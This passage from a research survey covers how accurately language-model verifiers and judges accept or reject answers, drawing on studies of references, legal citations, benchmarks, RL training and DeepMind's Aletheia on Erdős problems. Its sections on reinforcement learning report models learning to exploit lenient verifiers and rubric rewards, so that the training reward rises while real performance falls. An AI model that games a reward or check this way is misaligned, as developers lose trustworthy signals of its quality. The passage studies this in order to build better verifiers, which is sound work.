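A model's error rates can also change within a few months, even though its name stays the same. Kim and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 in May and again in September 2026 with the same prompt and settings. Its false acceptance rate fell from 25% to 9%, and its false rejection rate rose from 7% to 15%. Sonnet 4.6 also became stricter. The researchers attribute this to changes in the service behind the model name.

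### Agents that search for evidence

When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to bibliographic databases, its false acceptance rate fell from 16% to 3%, but its false rejection rate rose from 41% to 48%. Sonnet with a reference-checking tool accepted 1% of the false references but rejected 43% of the genuine ones, compared with 13% without the tool in the same period. The agents tended to reject a reference if even one database had no record of it, although no database is complete.

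In a simple experiment that searched for reference titles in three databases, the error rates depended heavily on the rule for rejecting a reference. Rejecting a reference if any database lacked its title excluded 73% of genuine references. Rejecting it only if all three lacked the title reduced this to 5%, but 75% of the false references then passed, because many of them had real titles with other details wrong.

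A two-stage system did much better, accepting 1% of the false references and rejecting 4% of the genuine ones. A rule-based program settled the clear cases, and Sonnet searched for evidence only on the remaining fifth. The researchers treat these results as an upper bound on performance because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

An agent that can search has more to check in legal citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from American appeal briefs filed before 2022, when few lawyers could have used language models. They invented citations, paired a case name with another case's reference, changed page numbers, replaced a word or two in quotations and misstated what courts had decided. They also added 300 model-written case summaries, which they checked by hand.

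The verifier had to pick out the faulty passages. The table gives the share of planted and other known errors that each model missed, and the share of the searching agents' flags that were wrong.

| Verifier | Errors missed without search | Errors missed with search | Wrong flags with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42% | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 33% | 83% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 35% | 71% |
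| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | 37% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69% | 45% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 59% | 88% |

Search reduced missed errors for every model tested with and without it, though only slightly for the smallest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used its native set-up, while the others ran in the researchers' framework, so its results don't isolate the effect of using Opus.

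With search, GPT-5 missed 5% of altered quotations, 17% of misstated decisions and 47% of wrong page numbers. Even a better model cannot detect a wrong page number if none of its sources contains the right one. Many page numbers are available only in commercial databases, and a fifth of the court opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Liu and colleagues investigated why a GPT-5 agent missed invented citations, mismatched case names and altered quotations. In 37% of these misses, the agent reached its limit of 30 steps before it had checked the citation, sometimes after repeating the same failed search. Another 31% came from failures such as stopping early, overlooking part of the text or returning an answer in the wrong format. Most of these false acceptances were therefore passages that the agent had not properly checked. If a system treats every unflagged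 passage as approved, its users cannot tell these passages from ones that passed a check.

The false alarms had a similar cause to those in the study of scientific references. The test included 132 correct citations that were missing from a free legal database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%, because GPT-5 more often looked for other sources. Some apparent false alarms were right, and the researchers changed the labels after GPT-5 found more than ten typing errors in original briefs they had assumed were correct. Planting an error makes the altered item's label reliable, but the unaltered items may still contain errors.

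### How planted errors differ from those that models make

Testing every verifier on the same planted errors is a good way to find blind spots, such as absent claims and swapped authors. These tests are less suited to predicting how often a verifier will accept errors in real work, because the researcher chooses the mix of errors. Kim and colleagues spread their planted errors fairly evenly across types, but of the 72 fabricated references they analysed from earlier audits, 40 were wholly invented works and only three were real papers with the wrong authors.

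Real errors also tend to be more obvious. In the public data, 79% of the real fabricated references had more than one faulty field, compared with 13% of those made by altering a genuine reference. Sonnet caught 95% of false references with more than one faulty field and 88% of those with only one. This difference makes a verifier look worse on planted errors than it would in practice.

But errors generated by simple rules can also be too easy to detect. The next table gives three models' false acceptance rates for false references from different origins.

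| Verifier | Altered by rule (410) | Written by a language model (90) | Collected from real papers (46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 34% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 13% | 27% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6% | 28% | 7% |

The model-written references were the hardest for all three verifiers. GPT-5.1 wrote them when asked for plausible fakes, so they may be more deceptive than references a model invents without being asked to. The real fabrications were about as easy as the rule-made alterations or easier, but there are only 46 of them, and somebody had already noticed each one.

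Kim and colleagues also tested the models on references that ChatGPT had produced without being asked to fabricate any. These came from an earlier study in which Walters and Wilder asked two versions of ChatGPT to write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked every reference by hand. The converted set contains 172 genuine references and 169 false ones. Sonnet accepted 14% of the false references and GPT-5.1 accepted 15%, close to their rates on the main test. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 71%, compared with 50% on the main test, perhaps because its knowledge of subjects outside machine learning was weaker.

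The hard cases resembled those among the planted errors. GPT-5.1 caught 96% of the wholly invented works but only a quarter of the real works with the wrong authors, although there were just 12 of these. False acceptance rates also depended on which model had made the mistakes. Sonnet accepted 6% of the false references from GPT-3.5 and 42% of those from GPT-4, which invented fewer works and made subtler errors.

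## Controlled experiments on size, authorship, reference answers and reasoning

The comparisons so far are between commercial models, which differ in size, training, price and strictness at once. Some researchers have tried to separate these factors by varying one at a time, such as the size of the verifier or the model that wrote the work. Most used open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, because developers release those in several otherwise similar sizes. Most of the problems have a known answer, so there is less doubt about which work is wrong.

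### Larger verifiers

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including school mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and Sudoku. The models solved the problems and then judged their own and each other's answers. The comparison by size covers 21 of the models, from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and a group of small models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

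Within each family, larger verifiers were more accurate and rejected fewer correct answers. False acceptance rates, however, changed unevenly with size and often rose, for instance when the DeepSeek models checked one another's work. A larger verifier can therefore accept more wrong answers and still be more accurate overall, if its false rejections fall enough to compensate.

Yang and colleagues compared upgrading a judge by size, using four Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with upgrading it by release, using four successive versions of MiniMax from M2 to M2.7. On three of the four datasets, the judge had to pick the better of two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. On the fourth, Judge's Verdict, it graded single answers on a three-level scale.

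| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (misleading pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM (general questions) | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena (user votes) | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, almost 19 times larger than the 1.7-billion version, was clearly better on two datasets and no better on the other two. The only single upgrade that produced a statistically significant gain was from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before it. However, testing one step at a time can miss a gradual improvement. On LLMBar, Qwen3 gained another 6 points between 4 and 32 billion parameters, over two steps that were not individually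 significant.

These figures are accuracies, so they don't show whether the judges became more or less lenient. The study found that better judges were less swayed by irrelevant features. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar, but still changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's.

A newer test of very small verifiers also found that size did not reliably predict performance. *PerMIT* (2026), which describes a system for protecting the stored memory of AI agents, paired Qwen3.5 verifiers of 2 and 4 billion parameters with seven different agent models. The larger verifier had a better combined score with four agents and a worse one with three, ranging from 25 points better to 17 points worse. It raised fewer false alarms about harmless items with five of the seven. Changing the agent affected the combined score more than changing the verifier did. With the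 2-billion-parameter verifier, the score varied by up to 45 points between agents.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that the generator matters. The study used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems. The verifiers saw no reference answers.

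Weak generators fail on easy problems that strong ones usually solve, so a direct comparison between generators would confuse their ability with the difficulty of the problems. The researchers therefore measured false acceptance only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer per generator for each problem.

False acceptance rates rose sharply with the generator's ability in all three subjects and for nearly every verifier. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its Youden's J for that generator would be only 0.17.

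Two problems may exaggerate this particular drop. Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the verifier, which may have made the verifier more lenient, as discussed below. Some answer keys may also be wrong. A strong generator makes few real errors, so correct answers that a faulty key marks as wrong would make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Neither problem is likely to explain a pattern that held for nearly all the verifiers.

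The examples that Zhou and colleagues examined suggest a reason. Weak generators often contradict themselves, and the verifier can notice the contradictions. A strong generator may overlook a case and then reason consistently from that mistake, so every later step looks sound.

Later research, including Iyengar's on programming tasks, has produced similar findings. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared three small models with Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4 on five benchmarks, and measured how well three model raters could tell each model's right answers from its wrong ones. The models that answered most accurately tended to be among the hardest to check, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognize.

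In Zhou and colleagues' main experiments, verifiers rejected more correct answers as problems became harder, while false acceptance rates showed no clear trend. This is probably because a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers. On harder problems its own answer is more often wrong, so it rejects correct answers that differ from it.

These results imply that filtering helps a strong generator less than a weak one. Suppose that one generator is right half the time and another 80% of the time, and that the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers from both. Suppose also that it accepts 32% of the weaker generator's wrong answers and 83% of the stronger one's, the rates measured above. Filtering then raises the weaker generator's accuracy from 50% to 75%, but the stronger one's only from 80% to 82%. With real models, filtering with GPT-4o on mathematics problems of moderate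 difficulty shrank the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

A better verifier did not always help. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. GPT-4o was clearly better at filtering answers from weak and middling generators on problems of medium difficulty. The two were nearly equal on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on answers from Qwen2.5-72B, mostly because neither improved the results much. Both verifiers accepted more than half of Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers on verbal reasoning problems, and GPT-4o accepted more of them than the small model did. A small verifier that matches a frontier model under such conditions may therefore not be good enough to use.

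### Leniency towards a model's own work and family

Lu and colleagues compared verifiers checking their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Filtering a model's answers raised accuracy most when the verifier came from another family and least when the model checked its own answers.

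The generator effect could explain part of this, because when a model checks itself, a stronger verifier is also a stronger generator, whose errors are harder to catch. But it can't easily explain the DeepSeek results. The largest DeepSeek model checked only smaller models in its family and the smallest checked only larger ones, yet false acceptance rates still rose with the size of the verifier.

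Lu and colleagues' explanation is that verifiers tend to accept solutions that resemble their own. They tested this on 12 models by representing each solution's meaning as a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists were for each pair of models. Verifiers accepted more of a generator's errors when the two models' solutions were more alike, both within and across model families. A second measure, based on how well the verifier could predict the generator's text, gave the same result.

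Similarity is probably a better guide than the family name. For example, this study counts the DeepSeek models as a separate family, although they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. The evidence is still a correlation, and two models may write alike because they are equally capable.

A simplified calculation shows how shared mistakes could make false acceptance rise with size. Suppose a verifier solves each problem itself and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. It then rejects a correct answer whenever it gets the problem wrong, so false rejections fall as it becomes better at solving. A wrong answer passes only if the verifier makes the same mistake, which gives

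false acceptance rate = (1−*q*)·*m*,

where *q* is the share of the problems the generator got wrong that the verifier solves correctly, and *m* is the chance that the verifier's wrong answer matches the generator's. A larger model should have a higher *q*. But if it is checking its own work or a close relative's, *m* may be higher too, because more consistent models repeat the same mistakes. With invented figures, a small verifier with *q* and *m* both at 30% accepts 21% of wrong answers, while a larger one with *q* at 50% and *m* at 60% accepts 30%. Real verifiers also read the steps of a solution, so this describes only part of what they do.

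Training in reasoning seems to strengthen the effect. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after their developer used reinforcement learning to train them to solve problems. After the training, the models became better at checking answers from other model families. They also rejected fewer of their own correct answers, but accepted more of their own wrong ones. They may accept more wrong answers because they already check their work while solving a problem, and are likely to miss the same errors when they check again. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

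Other studies disagree about how general this leniency is. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that verifiers favoured their own answers, on average more strongly when those answers were wrong. Models making the same mistakes when verifying as when answering would explain that difference better than a general preference for their own style, which would apply to right and wrong answers alike. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, used three frontier models as judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found no strong tendency for a judge to pass more responses from its own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found no significant preference among Llama, Qwen3 and Sarvam judges after adjusting for question difficulty and answer quality.

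That adjustment matters because a judge may score its own family's answers higher simply for being better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes this as a recurring problem in the research, although it also cites work that found judges favored their own family when grading with rubrics.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Lu and colleagues and *Verification Mirage* counted how often verifiers accepted answers known to be wrong, whereas the two studies that found no preference looked at failure rates or average scores. A verifier could accept more wrong answers from its own model family without giving that family higher scores overall. On present evidence, using a verifier from another family is a sensible precaution when answers are either right or wrong, but the benefit is less clear for judgements of quality or safety.

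### What a reference answer changes

If verifiers accept errors because they would make the same ones, giving them the correct answer should help. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 business and finance questions that finance professionals wrote and answered, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered the questions, and people marked each of the 1,200 answers three times. Five of the models then judged the answers with and without a reference answer.

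The judges had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | Questions it got right: human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Questions it got wrong: its own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong: human reference |
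|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer themselves. A correct reference removed most of this problem. Kappa shifts with the share of correct answers, which is probably lower on harder questions, so comparing the right-hand columns with the left-hand ones may mislead. The last three columns can be compared with each other because they cover the same answers.

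Across all the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without one. Where correct answers are available, supplying them may therefore improve grading more than using a larger verifier.

The reference answer has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had checked. It was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with one that people had deliberately made wrong. The wrong references mostly caused false rejections, because correct answers no longer matched them. GPT-4o occasionally detected the error. For example, it accepted a correct answer after identifying that the reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts.

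A wrong reference causes false acceptances when the generator has made the same mistake. This is most likely when the same model wrote both the answer and the reference and is also the verifier. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted more of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers, whatever reference they had. The gap was particularly large when judges had no reference or one they had written themselves, and smaller when a human had written the reference.

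In an early result, GPT-4 graded mathematics better after solving the problems separately, but its reference solutions can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 references that MT-Bench supplies for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

The benefit was much larger here than in the tests on competition proofs, where adding a correct proof changed accuracy by about 3 points at most. A finance question usually has one result that the verifier can look for in the answer. Two correct proofs may have little in common, so a verifier given a correct proof still has to follow the argument in the one it is grading. The proof tests also used stronger models, which may have benefited less from a reference.

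Reference answers probably help most where checking is no easier than solving. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, but a model that doesn't know a fact has no comparable way to check it.

### Extra reasoning

Reasoning models can spend more computation on checking an answer. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning with three small Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. As judges, the models picked the better of two answers in three benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, knowledge, safety and general chat.

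| Judge | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Tokens used with reasoning, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 times |

Reasoning helped the smallest model most, but Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning was still less accurate than Qwen3-4B without it. The smaller model with reasoning would also cost about eight times as much as the larger one without it, assuming that cost per token is proportional to size and that the two models write about equally long verdicts without reasoning. The choice between adding reasoning and using a larger model is less obvious for Qwen3-4B, since with reasoning it beat the 8-billion-parameter model without it by more than 4 points.

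Reasoning helped mainly in mathematics and programming. In one problem, a judge compared two answers on how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, it chose the more detailed answer, which had miscounted the factors of 7 in 49. With reasoning, it did the calculation and chose the correct answer. On knowledge and safety questions, reasoning helped little and sometimes made the judgments worse. When two answers disagreed about a medical test, the judge chose correctly without reasoning but incorrectly after reasoning at length about side issues.

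Using reasoning only where it helps would therefore save money, but the models could not identify those cases. When asked beforehand whether they needed reasoning, they answered yes for more than 99% of items. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a small separate program trained to make the choice. For a pair of models based on Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 80.9% accuracy at 2.9 times the basic cost, compared with 79.9% at 4.1 times the basic cost when always using reasoning.

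A judge choosing between two answers never has to reject both, because one is always better, so its accuracy is not a false acceptance rate. Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence, having repeated part of their study with reasoning versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Unlike ordinary models, these verifiers got better at catching errors as problems got easier, but they too caught fewer errors when the generator was stronger.

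### Why neither size nor price fixes the false acceptance rate

Results from newer models support some of these findings better than others. Capability is also only weakly linked to false acceptance among models from 2026. In Yin and colleagues' test of model-written checking programs, GPT-6-astra ranked first of 19 models on balanced accuracy, yet its programs accepted slightly more ordinary wrong solutions than programs by the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benefit of reasoning is consistent with Grayzel's result that GPT-OSS-120B agreed with experts much more often at high reasoning effort.

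Several studies support the effect of the generator, although few include generators as recent as GPT-5.1, which wrote the hardest false references in Kim and colleagues' tests. Judges' leniency towards their own model family is less certain, since the one test with current frontier judges did not find a strong effect. Nobody has repeated Krumdick and colleagues' experiment in the same form on 2026 models. Newer models can answer more of its questions, so a reference answer probably helps them less there, but it may still help on questions that are hard for them.

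Larger or more expensive models are usually better at solving problems, which mainly makes them less likely to reject a correct answer because they got a different one. Whether they also accept fewer wrong answers depends on how strict they are and whether they would make the same mistakes as the generator. Price determines neither. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B are similarly priced but differed in strictness on proofs.

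A false acceptance rate therefore depends on the verifier, the generator and the kind of task. It can change even if the verifier stays the same, for example when a team switches to a better generator.

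## What happened where verifiers were in use

The studies so far tested verifiers on work collected for the tests. When people act on the verdicts, a false acceptance can raise a benchmark score, reward a model in training for a bad answer, or lead a mathematician to read a wrong proof.

### Benchmarks scored by a model

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 medical benchmark, uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. Arora and colleagues, who built the benchmark, compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' on 34 common criteria and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with "met" as the positive class and one with "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of the medical summaries in Google's search results, repeated the check on 3,000 of the graded responses and got 0.707.

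The score is therefore reproducible, but it doesn't show how lenient the grader is. If half the criteria are met, a grader that accepts 46% of the unmet criteria and rejects 11% of the met ones has a macro-F1 of 0.71. Swapping those two rates gives the same score.

Physicians also disagree with one another, which limits how well any grader can score. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested graders on 52 cases from HealthBench's public data. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 when compared with the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.728 when compared with each other.

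*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, reports how well large and small model graders agree with hand marking and how much they cost. Agents try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, and a model checks their work against rubrics with 8,316 requirements across 20 papers. An expert can take tens of hours to mark one attempt. The paper tested five graders on hand-marked partial replications of five papers.

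| Grader | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | none |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The cheapest grader scored closer to guessing than to o3-mini. But o3-mini, also a small model, scored nearly as well as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost, and better than the more expensive GPT-4o. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the grader for the benchmark.

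The paper's main results don't include a false acceptance rate, but one benchmark score suggests an upper limit. Agents running on o3-mini scored 2.6% on average, so the grader can hardly have accepted more than about 3% of the unmet requirements in their work, weighted by importance. Much of that work was probably easy to reject, because an attempt automatically failed two of the three types of requirement if it had no script for reproducing the results. The grader might accept unmet requirements more often in a nearly complete replication with one faulty experiment.

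Researchers were still using GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench in 2026. Keeping the same grader makes new scores comparable with old ones. But errors can become harder to catch as the models being graded improve, so a check that used answers from 2025 may understate how many errors the grader accepts now.

Newer medical benchmarks validate their graders in similar ways. *ClinConsensus* (2026) follows HealthBench's macro-F1 method. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its grader with the majority vote of three senior physicians, using macro-F1, accuracy and kappa. The grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval includes their average. A grader could meet that standard while being more lenient than any of the physicians. *JHealthBench-L* also measures whether the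 grader's scores are too high or too low on average, which reveals overall leniency but lets opposite errors cancel out. None of these measures is a false acceptance rate, although the counts used for macro-F1 are enough to calculate one.

### Why some errors slow training and others ruin it

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, as in the theory described earlier.

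Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, calculate the average effect of such errors when a verifier reverses the rewards of a whole group of answers with probability *p*. A reversal pushes the model equally hard in the wrong direction, so the average push is 1−2*p* times the correct one. This factor equals J when both error rates are *p*. With a 20% chance of reversal, the model still moves in the right direction on average, at 60% of the strength. The calculation leaves out some features of real training, such as limits on the size of each update.

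In one set of experiments, Qwen3-8B learned to write short Python programs. Reversing the rewards for 20% of the groups of programs left its results late in training within 1 percentage point of error-free training, although the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly 3 points. At 40%, its best result was 8 points lower. Errors on individual programs did more damage because they change which programs in a group look best. Reversing the rewards for 10% of individual programs lowered the best result from 0.900 to 0.864.

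Models also differ in how well they tolerate reward errors. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed.

Wrong answers that a verifier reliably accepts do more damage, because training makes them more common. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word. By the end of training, the model solved 0.6% of arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct verifier.

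When a similar trick worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. If 70% of the other answers in a group earn the reward, answers that use a trick with a 50% success rate earn less on average than the others, so they become rarer.

False acceptances also do less harm if the model can't learn to cause them. In another study in the survey, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed the model's real accuracy. The tests accepted some wrong programs, but the share of such programs did not grow over 800 training steps.

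Language models used as verifiers can be easier to exploit than rule-based checkers, and some accept answers with no content. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the rewards that verifiers gave during mathematics training with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers. The models in training learned to exploit verifiers that had been specially trained for checking, but not a rule-based checker or a small verifier without that training.

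The evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### A 4-billion and a 30-billion-parameter verifier

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the software tests with language models. The verifier read each program and, without running it, predicted whether it would pass three tests. One training run used Qwen3-4B and another used Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers then ran the real tests on programs for 90 other problems. The table gives the average reward, which is roughly the share of tests passed.

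| Verifier used in training | Best reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 0.652 |

In the run with the smaller verifier, which had 4 billion parameters, the model got worse after an early peak, though Gupta and Joshi describe the run as a plateau. The model kept about 42% of the improvement that real tests produced, compared with 96% in the run with the larger verifier. The smaller verifier's reward kept rising while the model's real performance fell, so a developer watching only that reward would have thought training was going well.

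Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of correct work. The smaller one had lower precision, which suggests that false acceptances caused the poor training. But precision also falls when the generator produces less correct work, so the poor training could itself explain some of the difference. Each verifier was used in only one run.

The larger verifier may not have cost much more to run. It uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs no more computation per token than the smaller one, though it needs more memory.

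### Rubric rewards under a weak verifier

Software tests provide a fairly reliable standard, but medical and scientific answers usually have to be checked against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers, but its verdicts were not used in training.

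GPT-OSS-120B was the strong verifier in this study, although it was the cheapest one in Grayzel's trial. The results therefore show that weak verifiers are dangerous, but they don't show that all cheap ones are.

The researchers counted the criteria that the verifier had begun to accept since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier, but that all three panel models rejected.

| Verifier and subject | Share rejected at the start | Later in training |
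|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 15–21% | no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 19–28% | no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The shares of false acceptances cover only new acceptances, so they are not false acceptance rates. They could rise even if the verifier became no more lenient, because false acceptances make up more of the new ones when real improvements run out.

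Scores on HealthBench are separate evidence that the weak verifier did harm. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing a quarter of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

A test on fixed answers would have given little indication that the outcomes would differ so much. Measured against human experts' labels, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3% in medicine and 74.5% in science, only 4 to 6 points below GPT-OSS-120B, which scored about as well as the members of the panel.

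The paper's initial comparison of verifiers reports a "false-positive rate" of 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini in medicine, but this is the share of all criteria, rather than of unmet criteria, that the verifier wrongly accepted. If 70% of the criteria were unmet, the false acceptance rate would be about 15%. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly accepted 37.1% of all medical criteria, so its false acceptance rate was at least 37%. A model with the same name had worked well as the larger verifier for Python programs.

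Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 false acceptances into three types, each accounting for roughly a third:

- The answer met only part of a requirement.
- The verifier inferred something the answer did not state.
- The answer covered a related topic or idea but not the specific point required.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix was almost the same.

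Even the stronger verifier did not guarantee better answers. In medicine, panel models using the rubric chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something and little of it penalised mistakes, so a verifier can apply the rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer.

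### The Erdős problems

Searches for new mathematical results show what happens when few of the candidate solutions are correct. A public website tracks the unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a system called Aletheia on the 700 problems still listed as open. Aletheia, based on Gemini Deep Think, writes proofs, checks them in ordinary language and revises them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports how many solutions survived each stage.

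| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions the verifier let through | 212 |
| Solutions that experts could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 solutions the verifier accepted, 137 were fundamentally flawed, so its precision was 31.5%. Precision was 6.5% if only solutions to the intended problem count as correct.

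The verifier's false acceptance rate is unknown because nobody graded the 488 cases it rejected, but it was at least about 22%. The verifier accepted 137 wrong solutions, and if all 488 rejected solutions were also wrong, it accepted 137 of 625. If some of the 488 were correct, the rate was higher. This rate is per problem. Aletheia can revise a rejected proof and check it again, so the rate per check may have been lower.

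Precision was low partly because few of the solutions were correct. If the verifier rejected no correct solutions, then about 9% of all the solutions were correct, and a 22% false acceptance rate gives the observed precision of 31.5%. With the same error rates on a batch that was half correct, precision would be 82%. To reach 90% precision on the Erdős problems, the false acceptance rate would have to be about 1%.

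The verifier was still useful because it cut the number of solutions experts had to read from 700 to 212. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant fields, narrowed these to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely. If the team had published every solution the verifier accepted, about two thirds would have been wrong.

Fifty of the technically correct solutions addressed a different problem from the one Erdős intended. Some problem statements contained mistakes, but more often Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term because it lacked the website's definitions. Formal proof checking, in which a computer verifies every step, would not prevent this, since it can confirm a valid proof of the wrong statement.

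The experts had the most difficulty finding out whether a solution was already known. The team at one stage counted nine new solutions, but further searching reduced this to five of the 13, with the other eight already in the literature. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives a later count of four new and nine known.

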